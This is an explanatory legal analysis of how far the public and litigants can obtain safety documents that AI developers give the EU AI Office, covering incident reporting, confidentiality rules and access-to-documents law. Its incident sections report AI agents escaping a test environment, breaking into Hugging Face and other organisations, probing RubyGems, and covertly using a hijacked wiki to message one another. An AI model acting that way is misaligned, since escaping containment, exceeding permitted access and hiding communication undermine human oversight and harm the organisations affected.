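# Can the public and litigants obtain what AI developers tell safety regulators?

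## What do AI developers tell regulators, and how could others obtain it?

Companies that build advanced AI models give regulators information about them that they do not give the public, such as test results, estimates of what could go wrong, and accounts of what did. The European Union has an elaborate system for this under its AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and sets rules for developers of general-purpose AI models. These models can do many different tasks and underlie products such as chatbots and AI agents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers. It holds or can request a growing file on each of them, and they publish only some of what is in it.

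Other people would like to read the rest. A journalist may want to know whether a company knew of a danger before launch, a competitor may want to know how a safety filter works, and someone harmed by a chatbot may need evidence for a lawsuit. Their access also matters to the AI Office, because a developer that expects its report to appear in a newspaper or a courtroom may include less in it.

### What reaches the AI Office

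The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also deal with risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's examples include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI.

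The July 2025 Code of Practice sets out specific documents for meeting those broad duties. Signing is voluntary. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed.

| Material | Legal status | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Duty under the Act | On request |
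| Safety framework | Promise under the Code | After the developer adopts or changes it |
| Model Report | Promise under the Code | Around the launch of the model |
| Serious incident report | Duty under the Act; the Code adds deadlines | "Without undue delay" |
| Answer to a formal information request | Duty under the Act | When the request falls due |
| Remarks in compliance dialogues, early briefings | Voluntary | At any time |

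Technical documentation describes how a model works and how the developer built and tested it. The developer has to write it whether or not anyone requests it, but Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) notes that the AI Office and national authorities receive it on request. So the AI Office may not have a copy for others to obtain.

A safety framework is a company-wide plan that sets out which dangers the developer tests for and which test results would make it add safeguards or hold a model back. The Model Report applies that plan to one model, describing what the developer found, what it did about it, and why it considers the launch acceptable. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it names neither document. Signatories of the Code have promised to use the two documents to show that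 they meet this requirement. Companies that haven't signed have the same obligations but must show compliance some other way. Christoph points to Commission guidelines under which these companies can expect more information requests, and more detailed ones.

Incident reports have a firmer legal basis because Article 55 of the Act itself requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The Code sets the deadlines. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The first report covers dates, victims, the chain of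 events, evidence of the model's involvement and the developer's response. Updates follow every four weeks. A final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, adds a root cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed and any pattern of near misses.

An incident report is very useful to someone with a claim against the developer. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether this principle will hold in practice. Even if it does, a claimant would care more about the facts in the report than about whether filing it counts as an admission.

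How much developers report is harder to say. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported that incident to the AI Office but did not report a second one, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In the second case, independent researchers had found OpenAI agents targeting RubyGems, a public software registry, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

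In a third case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, relying on Reuters, says a Commission spokesman confirmed that a report had arrived but declined to say when OpenAI sent it. The two accounts conflict, and timing may or may not explain why. Outsiders in this case cannot read the reports or be sure which ones exist.

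The EU AI Act is not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported, according to Euractiv. The Next Web adds that the duties in Article 55 apply once a model is on the market, whereas OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was internal and never released. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was still reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

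Developers also give regulators information voluntarily. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests, both told the Commission privately about their incidents before going public. The AI Office also holds what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and a developer discuss how the developer tests for risks and limits them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as "a first tool of choice". What a developer says in a meeting enters the AI Office's files only if somebody writes it down, and the resulting document is an official's note, in the official's words, which the developer may never see.

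### What the AI Office can demand

The duties on developers began on 2 August 2025. The AI Office could talk to developers from then on but could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

The AI Office can now demand information and documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for developers that ignore an information request. That looks like a mistake, because Article 101 of the Act applies the 3% ceiling to developers that don't answer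 or that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, as it does to other breaches. So a developer that gives the regulator misleading or incomplete answers to keep information from litigants risks a fine.

The AI Office used its power to ask questions within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 and remarks that they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described the contents in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

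- how developers keep people, or an AI, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said not every developer had received the safety questions, because the Commission was already in close contact with some.

It is not clear how many companies received the safety questions. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received a separate set of questions on copyright. MLex, a regulatory news service, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) cite a Commission spokesman as saying that the requests to those companies also covered safety. Mätzler's account may reconcile the two versions, since he says that developers of models with systemic risk received questions in addition to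 the general ones.

Companies must by law answer a formal request. According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer, the Commission can issue a new request, and can fine the company if it still does not respond.

More requests followed in October, about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, says the AI Office sent the requests because it found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) reports that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are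 becoming harder to monitor. Drawing on a Bloomberg story, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing replies in early December and that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

The legal status of a fact can therefore change over time. For example, a company might mention a breach in an informal call with a regulator, then have to describe it three months later in a compulsory written answer.

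### Three routes for outsiders

Anyone can ask the Commission for the AI Office's copy through an access request, without filing a lawsuit or giving a reason, so this route suits journalists and competitors. It also has the widest consequences, because applicants can usually share the contents of documents they receive this way. The Commission can refuse on several grounds, including commercial interests, and the AI Act adds a confidentiality rule for officials who handle the material. If a national authority holds a copy of an incident report, an applicant can also request it from that authority under the country's records law.

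A person suing the developer can seek the developer's copy through a disclosure order. The claimant has to persuade a judge that the evidence is relevant, and the judge can limit who sees it, but the order can also cover documents that the developer never sent to EU regulators. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive gives injured people a right to ask for such an order. In the United States, the parties exchange evidence through discovery, which is much broader, and a judge steps in mainly when they disagree.

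The court can also ask the regulator for its file. In the Zwartveld case of 1990, a Dutch judge investigating fraud in the fishing trade asked the Commission for its inspectors' reports, and the Commission refused. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the Commission has a duty to help national courts and must hand over such reports unless it has pressing reasons not to. Zwartveld was a criminal inquiry into fishing, so a civil claim about a chatbot may not go the same way. But unlike the other routes, this one lets a claimant who distrusts the developer get what the company told the regulator directly from the regulator, and compare it with what the company knew.

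### Pre-existing documents and regulatory submissions

Pre-existing documents, such as test logs, bug reports and emails between engineers, exist whether or not the developer reports to anyone. Developers write regulatory submissions, such as Model Reports, incident reports and answers to information requests, for a regulator to read.

The difference matters because a developer can decide how much to put in a submission, but leaving test logs out doesn't erase them. Destroying them when it expects a lawsuit would itself be a serious matter. Even if a law kept every Model Report from claimants, a court could still order the developer to disclose the logs. The claimant would lose the finished account, in which the company has gathered the scattered facts, interpreted them and recorded when it knew them.

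The Code has signatories track information that might later explain an incident and keep their documentation for at least five years. Developers create these records because of regulation, but they may keep them in their own files and never send them to the AI Office.

An invented example makes the distinction easier to hold on to. Suppose that a developer is about to launch a chatbot and sends the AI Office a Model Report. The company, the chatbot and the figures are all fictional. The report records:

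- (a) that the chatbot encouraged self-harm in 3% of long test conversations;
- (b) how the filter against this works;
- (c) that two staff members advised delaying the launch.

Later a user comes to harm, and the family sues.

Item (a) is based on the test conversations. The family's lawyers can ask a court for those, so the developer would gain little against the family by leaving the 3% out of its report. A journalist would have a harder time getting them, because the company holds the logs and the AI Office has only the report. Item (b) is based on engineering documents, and the people eager to read those include competitors and anyone who wants to get around the filter.

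Whether others could obtain item (c) depends on how the two employees happened to give their advice. If they put it in an email, that email is a pre-existing document like any other. If they gave it aloud in a meeting where nobody took minutes, the Model Report may be the only written record of it, and that record exists because the developer was candid. The family's lawyers could try to question the two employees, but they would first have to know there was something to ask about.

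## What does the AI Act's promise of confidentiality cover?

The AI Act requires the AI Office, up to a point, to keep secret the Model Report from the fictional developer in the last example. But this duty falls on the people who receive the report, so it doesn't cover the developer's own copy.

### Article 78

The central rule is Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires those involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. It binds the Commission (and so the AI Office), the national authorities that police products on the market, the bodies that certify those products, and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation", such as an outside expert whom the AI Office hires to test a model. Article 55(3) confirms that the duty covers whatever the developers of the most advanced models hand over under their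 safety duties, including trade secrets.

Under *Article 113* of the AI Act, the confidentiality rule has applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone. It therefore covers the informal talks held during that first year.

Article 78 doesn't make everything a developer sends secret. Recipients have to handle information in a way that protects certain interests, among them:

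- intellectual property, trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code;
- inspections, investigations and audits under the Act;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings.

In the invented Model Report, the description of the self-harm filter is a trade secret on almost any view. The finding that the chatbot encouraged self-harm in 3% of long conversations is harder to classify. EU law treats information as a trade secret if it is secret, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The developer could argue that the 3% figure has commercial value because publishing it would drive customers away. A critic would answer that the same is true of any embarrassing fact, and that trade secret law exists to protect know-how. The figure may still be "confidential business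 information", a looser category that Article 78 doesn't define.

Article 78 requires officials to respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", and that law includes statutes that oblige public bodies to release documents. If the duty is read as subject to those statutes, an official who releases part of a Model Report because the EU's access-to-documents law requires it does not breach Article 78. A developer would prefer to read the phrase as adding every other secrecy rule to the duty, which would strengthen it. Because both disclosure and secrecy laws exist, the phrase alone doesn't settle which reading is right, but it makes Article 78 hard to treat as an absolute ban on release.

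Article 78's protection of trade secrets also has exceptions, which come from Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive. That 2016 law lets companies sue people who take or leak their secrets, but Article 5 gives those people four defences. The defences cover people who were exercising freedom of expression, including press freedom; revealing misconduct to protect the public interest; telling their worker representatives what those representatives needed to know; or protecting a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises.

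The drafters wrote these defences for lawsuits between private parties, so they fit awkwardly into a rule for officials. Suppose an employee of the AI Office leaks part of an incident report because it shows that a developer broke the law. The employee could argue that Article 78 doesn't protect a trade secret in that situation, but would still be accountable for breaching the staff's duty of professional secrecy. The defences are less useful to a journalist who requests the same pages, because they may allow an official to disclose a trade secret but don't require it.

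Under the rest of Article 78, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work and must delete it once they no longer need it for that purpose. They can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. So if a claimant sues years after an incident, the AI Office may have deleted its copy of a document while a foreign agency still has one.

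The AI Act's *Recital 167*, reproduced on the European Commission's site, gives "trustful and constructive cooperation" among national and EU authorities as the reason for the confidentiality rule. Authorities share files more readily when they trust each other to keep them confidential. The recital doesn't mention encouraging developers to be frank, although they may well be franker if they expect secrecy.

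### Professional secrecy

EU staff also have an older duty of confidentiality. *Article 339* of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2016) bars members of the EU's institutions and committees, officials and other staff from disclosing information of the kind that professional secrecy covers, in particular information about businesses, their commercial relations and their costs. The duty continues after they leave, so an engineer who moves from the AI Office to an AI company cannot share what other developers reported. Because the duty doesn't depend on the AI Act, it also covers what companies told officials before August 2025, for example while experts were drafting the Code of Practice. Article 339 doesn't cover national officials, who must follow Article 78 and their own country's law.

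In the Bank Austria case of 2006, which concerned a cartel of Austrian banks, the EU's lower court set three conditions for information to be "of the kind" that confidentiality covers. The information must be known to only a limited number of people, its disclosure must be liable to cause serious harm, and the interest at stake must deserve protection. The court held that a fined company's wish to hide the details of its infringement did not deserve protection, partly because the people it had harmed might need those details to claim compensation. That reasoning would help a family suing over a chatbot only if the Commission had already found an infringement. A Model Report normally describes risks, and a company can report serious risks without having broken any law.

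The EU can be ordered to pay damages for a breach of confidentiality. In 1973 Stanley Adams, an employee of the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, secretly gave the Commission documents about the company's illegal practices in the vitamin market. Commission officials later gave Roche copies that allowed it to identify Adams, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In 1985 the Court of Justice held that the Commission had breached its duty of confidentiality. It ordered the Commission to pay only half of the damage because Adams had been careless too, for instance by failing to warn the Commission that the documents could reveal their source. The Court also held that if someone volunteers information and asks for anonymity, an institution that accepts the information must respect that condition.

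### The developer's own copy

Both duties bind those who receive the information, and neither gives the developer a right to withhold its documents from a court. If a judge orders the developer to produce its own copy of the Model Report, complying breaches neither duty, because no official discloses anything.

A developer seems to have only a weak argument that it too is a person "involved in the application" of the Act. Article 78 covers information that someone obtained while carrying out tasks under the Act, and the developer did not obtain its own test results from anyone. The rule also exists partly for the developer's benefit, and the developer can publish its report whenever it likes.

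A better argument starts from Article 78(4), which preserves any duty to provide information under national criminal law but doesn't mention civil law. A lawyer could infer that the drafters meant confidentiality to prevail over civil court orders. But the confidentiality rule doesn't cover a developer's own papers, so they need no exemption from it. The omission matters more when a civil court asks the AI Office for its file, because the Commission could cite it as a reason to refuse, despite the duty to help national courts recognised in the Zwartveld ruling.

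Sometimes the regulator has the only copy of a model's test results. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the AI Office, when it tests a model itself, require the developer to disable logs that would record what the testers did. The developer may then never see the results, in which case a court order against the developer would not produce them.

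### What happens when the Commission opens a case

The same regulation sets out how the Commission handles confidential material in a case that may end in a fine. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Such a case runs as follows:

1. The Commission opens proceedings. It can demand information and test models before this point.
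2. If it suspects a breach, it sends the developer its preliminary findings.
3. The developer can ask to see the evidence. It has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in up to 50 pages plus annexes.
4. The Commission fines the developer or closes the case.

A developer that the Commission accuses has a right to see the evidence so that it can defend itself, which lawyers call "access to the file". Only the accused developer has this right, and it begins when the preliminary findings arrive. It is separate from an access request made by the public.

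| Who | What they can see | In what form |
|---|---|---|
| The accused developer | Documents mentioned in the preliminary findings | With secrets blacked out |
| Its named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts | In principle the whole file, apart from internal papers of the authorities | Unredacted, under terms of disclosure |
| Journalists, claimants and competitors | Nothing by this route | None |

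The file can contain other companies' secrets. Suppose the Commission asks two developers how they monitor their models after release, and uses the better answer as evidence against the other developer. That developer's lawyers could then read its competitor's answer in full.

The terms of disclosure are meant to stop those lawyers from passing on what they read. The outside advisers can't be employees of the accused developer, and they may not show the documents or describe their contents to anyone who hasn't signed the terms. An adviser who takes a job with the developer or one of its competitors during the investigation, or within three years of its end, must tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer have access to the documents. The Commission can make advisers read some or all documents at its premises. In exceptional circumstances, it can withhold a document even from them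 if the likely harm to the company that supplied it outweighs its importance for the defence.

Under Article 8(10) of the regulation, anyone who obtains the documents may use them only in the same case, or in related court or administrative proceedings about the AI Act. A developer that learned a competitor's secrets this way could not use them to sue that competitor over a patent, or freely pass them to a family claiming compensation.

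The limit in Article 8(10) covers documents that the developer "obtained through access to the file". It doesn't cover the Model Report or the reply to the accusations, because the developer wrote both. On its wording, it doesn't cover the preliminary findings either, because the Commission sends them directly to the developer before any access to the file. A claimant's lawyer would have good reason to ask for these findings, since they contain the Commission's account of what the developer did wrong.

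### Marking secrets and objecting to release

A company that wants the Commission to redact its secrets may have to identify them. The Commission can ask the supplier of a document to mark the confidential parts and name the companies or people they concern. It can also set a deadline for the supplier to justify each claim, provide a redacted version and briefly describe the information removed in each redaction.

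If the supplier ignores these requests, the Commission "may" treat the material as not confidential under Article 9(5), but it doesn't have to. Forgetting to stamp "confidential" on a page doesn't by itself forfeit protection, because the Commission has to make the requests first.

The Commission can also reject a claim of secrecy, either because the information isn't confidential or because an overriding interest favours disclosure. Under Article 9(6) it must tell the supplier, who has one week to object. If the supplier objects, the Commission can still adopt a reasoned decision to disclose, but it must wait at least a week after giving notice of that decision before disclosing the information. During that week the supplier can ask the EU courts to suspend the decision. The procedure follows AKZO Chemie, a 1986 competition case in which the Court of Justice held that a company must have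 a chance to go to court before the Commission gives its alleged secrets to someone else.

CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, found these safeguards too weak. Its response to the draft, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), objected that the Commission had too much freedom to decide what needed redacting, and asked that the one-week period be extendable in cases with many documents. The final text kept the one-week period. The regulation allows extensions of time limits that the Commission sets, but the regulation itself sets this one, so a company probably can't rely on getting more time.

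BSA (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, pointed out that nobody independent of the investigation oversees the procedure. In competition cases a hearing officer settles disputes over confidentiality, but the AI regulation doesn't provide for one. The complaint seems fair. A week would be tolerable if the person deciding had no stake in the case, but the institution that wants to use a document also decides whether it is secret.

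Civil society groups had the opposite concern. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argued that the confidentiality rules serve developers and the parties to a case but don't inform the public. The institute wanted the Commission to publish redacted summaries of its model evaluations. The final regulation doesn't require any, so a developer could fail a test without the public learning of it.

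### Material from before a case, and material from volunteers

Article 9(1) forbids the Commission from disclosing secrets in material it obtained "for the purposes of proceedings opened" under the regulation. Developers will usually have submitted Model Reports and incident reports, and taken part in compliance dialogues, long before any proceedings. On the English wording, Article 9(1) does not cover information provided in these ways, and its protection depends on Article 78 and professional secrecy.

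Unlike the English text, the Swedish version that the European Commission published covers information obtained *in order to open* proceedings, which would include at least some earlier material. All language versions of an EU law have equal force, so a court would have to reconcile them by looking at the rule's purpose. The gap in the English text becomes a problem when proceedings open, because the accused developer's advisers can see the whole file, including reports that other companies sent earlier for a different purpose. The ban in Article 9(1) may not cover those reports, although the terms of disclosure would still bind the advisers.

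Many cases may never reach that stage. Christoph describes a procedure in which a developer offers to fix a systemic risk, and the Commission makes the offer binding and takes no further action. If that happens before proceedings open, the material stays under Article 78. For now, Article 78 also covers OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies about their agents' break-ins.

Under Article 9(2), the Commission must tell people whose documents it obtains for open proceedings that the accused developer may get access to them. Anyone who supplies documents voluntarily agrees to that access by doing so, but not to publication or to use in a lawsuit for damages. A developer that volunteers information about its own product therefore gives up little confidentiality in a case against itself. The rule matters more to others who help the investigation, such as outside researchers, competitors and companies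 that build applications on the developer's model.

Companies of the last kind may depend on the developer for their business. Uuk warned that a developer could punish a complainant with worse access or higher prices, and asked for an explicit rule that the complainant's identity is confidential, but the final text has no such rule. A complainant can argue that its name counts as "other confidential information", and the Adams judgment would support that argument, but it would be safer to ask for anonymity before sending anything.

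A supplier would gain little by waiting for a formal request, because the Commission can also show the accused developer's advisers documents it obtained by compulsion. A supplier that was compelled can at least say that it never agreed.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code's safety chapter has its own passage on confidentiality, but it doesn't add protection, since a voluntary code could hardly promise more than the law does. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that the AI Office will treat information it receives under the Code in accordance with Article 78.

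Signatories must let the AI Office see their safety frameworks and Model Reports without redactions. The only exception for Model Reports is for national security laws, so a developer that worries about leaks can't black out the details of its filter before submitting the report. Signatories may, however, redact incident reports as far as other EU law requires, for example to protect victims' personal data.

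The public gets only summaries, and only in some cases. Signatories promise to publish a shortened framework and Model Report "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A summary of a Model Report must describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment at a high level, but the developer need not publish a summary if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier model. The invented developer could publish a sentence about rare failures in long conversations and leave out the 3%. The family's lawyers would still learn from that sentence that the company had run such tests, and they could ask a court for the results.

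Signatories of the Code must keep their descriptions of a model's architecture, test results and safeguards for at least ten years after they put the model on the market, but the AI Office must delete data it no longer needs. The developer's archive is therefore likely to be the better source for an old claim.

Samwald and colleagues put the assurance that an incident report admits no wrongdoing in the recitals, the introductory statements before the commitments. It records a shared understanding among companies that signed a voluntary document, and it doesn't bind a court or an injured person. It also covers only the act of reporting, not the report's contents. If a developer writes in its root cause analysis that its filter failed because an update had disabled it, a judge can accept that filing the report admitted nothing and still treat that sentence as evidence about the filter.

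### Does Article 78 confuse regulators with the public?

The Maltese lawyer Gauci argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that the AI Act fails to distinguish between disclosing information confidentially to an authority and disclosing it to the public. Gauci says companies can therefore claim trade secrecy to withhold information from regulators, who would have to litigate before they could see it.

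The text of the Act doesn't support most of this. Gauci writes that under Article 78 secrecy "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but those words don't appear in the adopted version. Gauci also treats "strictly necessary" as a condition for disclosure, whereas in Article 78 the phrase limits what authorities may request. A rule about how officials must handle trade secrets makes sense only if officials receive them. Developers that withhold information from the AI Office risk a fine, and the Act has no general exemption for trade secrets.

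Gauci does have a point that the "strictly necessary" limit can create friction, though. CCIA Europe cited it when arguing that the Commission should get access to a model only as a last resort. Companies can use the limit to dispute how much the AI Office asks for, and a dispute takes time even when the company loses.

Gauci also called for procedures that would let authorities and experts examine secrets under strict conditions, with deadlines for companies to justify their claims. The implementing regulation now provides for outside advisers, terms of disclosure and such deadlines, but mainly to give an accused developer a fair hearing, and they don't help anyone else who wants to see the evidence. Gauci also relies on the 2025 Dun & Bradstreet judgment, in which the Court of Justice required courts and authorities to weigh trade secrets case by case against a person's right to an explanation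 of an automated credit decision.

The criticism applies most strongly to what happens after the AI Office has the information. Article 78 has separate rules for exchanges between authorities, including foreign ones, but it doesn't distinguish between disclosing a Model Report to a civil court and disclosing it to a newspaper. Apart from the borrowed trade secret exceptions, it has no test for when the public's interest in a safety finding outweighs the developer's interest in secrecy. An official handling a journalist's request has to look for that test in the EU's access-to-documents law.

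## How does EU access-to-documents law apply to a safety report?

*Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2001), the EU's access-to-documents law, gives the public a right to see documents held by the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, and lists the grounds on which they can refuse. Article 78 of the AI Act is not one of those grounds, so the Commission can't refuse to release a Model Report simply because Article 78 requires officials to keep it confidential. It has to show that release would harm an interest that the access law protects. The rules of procedure that the European Commission (2024) adopted in December 2024 support this reading, because they impose the general duty of confidentiality on staff "without prejudice to" the access law.

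### Who can ask, and for what

Any EU citizen or resident can apply, as can any company with a registered office in the EU. The law also lets the Commission accept applications from anyone else, which it did for years until the 2024 rules ended the practice. A family in the United States that is suing a developer therefore has no right to apply, but a European journalist or lawyer could request the same document without giving a reason. Applicants must give their names, but the Commission won't pass them on to the company that wrote the document, so a developer may never learn that a competitor asked for its report.

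The right of access covers documents the Commission holds, whether its staff wrote or received them. It clearly covers a Model Report that a developer has delivered to the AI Office, as well as the answers to the August 2026 information requests. Those requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

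If a developer lets officials read a report on its own server without giving them a copy, there may be no document to request, because the 2024 rules treat a document as received only if the sender intentionally delivered it. The Commission also doesn't have to create new documents, and the access law doesn't cover requests for information. Someone can use the law to request the incident reports OpenAI has filed, but not to ask how many there are.

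Access requests may turn up little about informal contacts with developers. Under the 2024 rules, the Commission "holds" documents that staff have registered, and files created in its own IT systems and stored on its devices or cloud service. An unregistered attachment from a developer may fall outside both categories. Staff must register important information that isn't short-lived, and the system deletes unregistered emails after six months. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* criticises the definition as too narrow. The environmental law group ClientEarth went to court over the 2024 rules in September 2025, as Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice* (2025) reports.

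If the Commission denies having a document, the courts presume it is telling the truth, but an applicant can rebut the presumption. Matina Stevi, a New York Times reporter, did so after asking for text messages between the Commission's president and the head of Pfizer. The EU's lower court, the General Court (2025), annulled the refusal because the Commission gave no plausible explanation for not having the messages. A journalist with good evidence that a developer had briefed officials by text could rely on that judgment.

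### From request to court

A request can go through four stages:

1. The applicant describes the document. The department that holds it has 15 working days to answer and can take another 15 in exceptional cases.
2. If the department refuses, releases only part or doesn't answer, the applicant can make a confirmatory application, which asks the Commission's Secretary-General to look again. The same time limits apply.
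3. After a second refusal, or silence, the applicant can complain to the European Ombudsman or sue in the General Court. The Ombudsman is free to use but can't order the Commission to release anything.
4. If the court annuls the refusal, the Commission must make a new decision, which may still withhold the document on a different ground.

The Commission often misses these deadlines. The European Parliament's *Public access to documents* (2026) notes that it was late in 85% of reviewed cases, and that in 60% of cases the delay exceeded 60 working days. The law provides no penalty for lateness. Challenging a refusal in court takes much longer, possibly longer than a lawsuit over a chatbot. *EU Commission loses another court case over pesticide doc access* (Eccles and Brzeziński, 2026) reports that ClientEarth won a case in March 2026 over pesticide documents that the Commission had refused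 to release in 2021.

Applicants who go to court do fairly well, though. The General Court gave six judgments on access to Commission documents in 2025 and annulled the Commission's decision at least partly in five.

### Release to one applicant is release to everyone

Once the Commission releases a document under this law, it can't refuse the document to later applicants or redact it more heavily for them. The 2024 rules also require the Commission to publish released documents online. An American lawyer who had no right to apply could then download the Model Report and try to use it in court. Under the AI Act, people who see the Commission's case file may use it only in proceedings about the Act, but the access law has no equivalent rule for the documents it releases.

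The Commission therefore can't use this law to give a report to an injured family while keeping it from newspapers and competitors. Officials have to consider what would happen if everyone read it, so the family's personal need for the document doesn't help its request. In 2007 José María Sison lost a case over access to the documents behind the EU's decision to put him on its terrorism list. The Court of Justice held that the law serves the general public, and that an institution can't take account of an applicant's particular interest in a document.

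### The grounds for refusal

The Commission has to explain how release could "specifically and actually" undermine the protected interest, whichever ground for refusal it relies on. A purely hypothetical risk isn't enough.

Public security is the strongest ground for refusing access, because the Commission must refuse if release would undermine it, even when there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Sison judgment gives institutions wide discretion in judging such risks. This ground would probably cover test results showing how far a model could help someone make a pathogen, and descriptions of weaknesses in the security that protects the model from theft. A developer can't get extra protection by marking its report "secret", because the law's special rules for classified documents cover only documents from public bodies.

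An overriding public interest can defeat the other grounds discussed here. A developer would normally cite the commercial interests ground, which protects companies, including their intellectual property. The PTC and MSD cases below address what a company must prove to rely on it.

The ground for protecting court proceedings and legal advice probably won't help a developer that is being sued. In *Franchet and Byk* (2006), a case about an EU fraud inquiry, the EU's lower court applied the court proceedings part to documents drawn up solely for particular proceedings. Later rulings extended it to some papers whose release would put one side at an unfair disadvantage. But a developer writes a Model Report to launch a model, usually before anyone has sued. The legal advice part mainly protects an institution's ability to get frank advice from its own lawyers, so it's uncertain whether it would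 cover a letter from the developer's lawyers in the AI Office's file.

The Commission can also refuse if release would undermine the purpose of an inspection, investigation or audit. In *France v Schlyter* (2017), the Court of Justice defined an investigation as a structured and formalised procedure in which the Commission collects and analyses information so that it can take a position. The Commission doesn't have to suspect an offence. OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers about their agents' break-ins fit that definition well, especially if formal proceedings follow. A routine Model Report fits less well, but the AI Office could later make it part of an investigation. A journalist may therefore have the best chance of getting a report before any investigation opens, although few people have a reason to ask for it then.

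The decision-making ground requires more harm than the others, because release must *seriously* undermine the Commission's decision-making. While a decision is pending, the ground can cover a document the Commission received from outside. Once the decision is made, it covers only opinions for internal use within the institution, such as an AI Office official's note on a Model Report. The AI Office doesn't approve models before launch, so it may have no pending decision to cite.

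The Commission could still argue that publication would make developers less frank and its future decisions worse. It lost with a similar argument in the pesticide case, where it claimed that releasing national governments' positions would strain their trust in the Commission. Companies might react differently from governments, but the Commission would need evidence that they do.

### When does the public interest win?

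Applicants usually have to identify a specific public interest in the document, because a general appeal to transparency is rarely enough. The European Parliament cites one successful case, in which the Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public's interest in reading technical standards for toy safety outweighed the Commission's grounds for refusal. The court reasoned that people should be able to read the law, and those standards had legal effects. A Model Report has no such effects, so someone requesting one would need a different argument, such as that users can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about.

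Environmental campaigners can obtain information about emissions into the environment more easily, because EU law treats the public interest in releasing it as overriding, even if release harms a company's commercial interests. The EU has no similar rule for dangers that a developer finds in an AI model.

### What a developer has to prove

Before deciding whether to release a document written by a third party, such as a developer's safety report, the Commission must consult the author unless it is already clear whether the document should be released. The developer gets at least five working days to reply. It cannot veto the release, but if it explicitly objects and the Commission still plans to release the document, the Commission must notify the developer and wait ten working days. During that time, the developer can ask the General Court to annul the decision and suspend the release.

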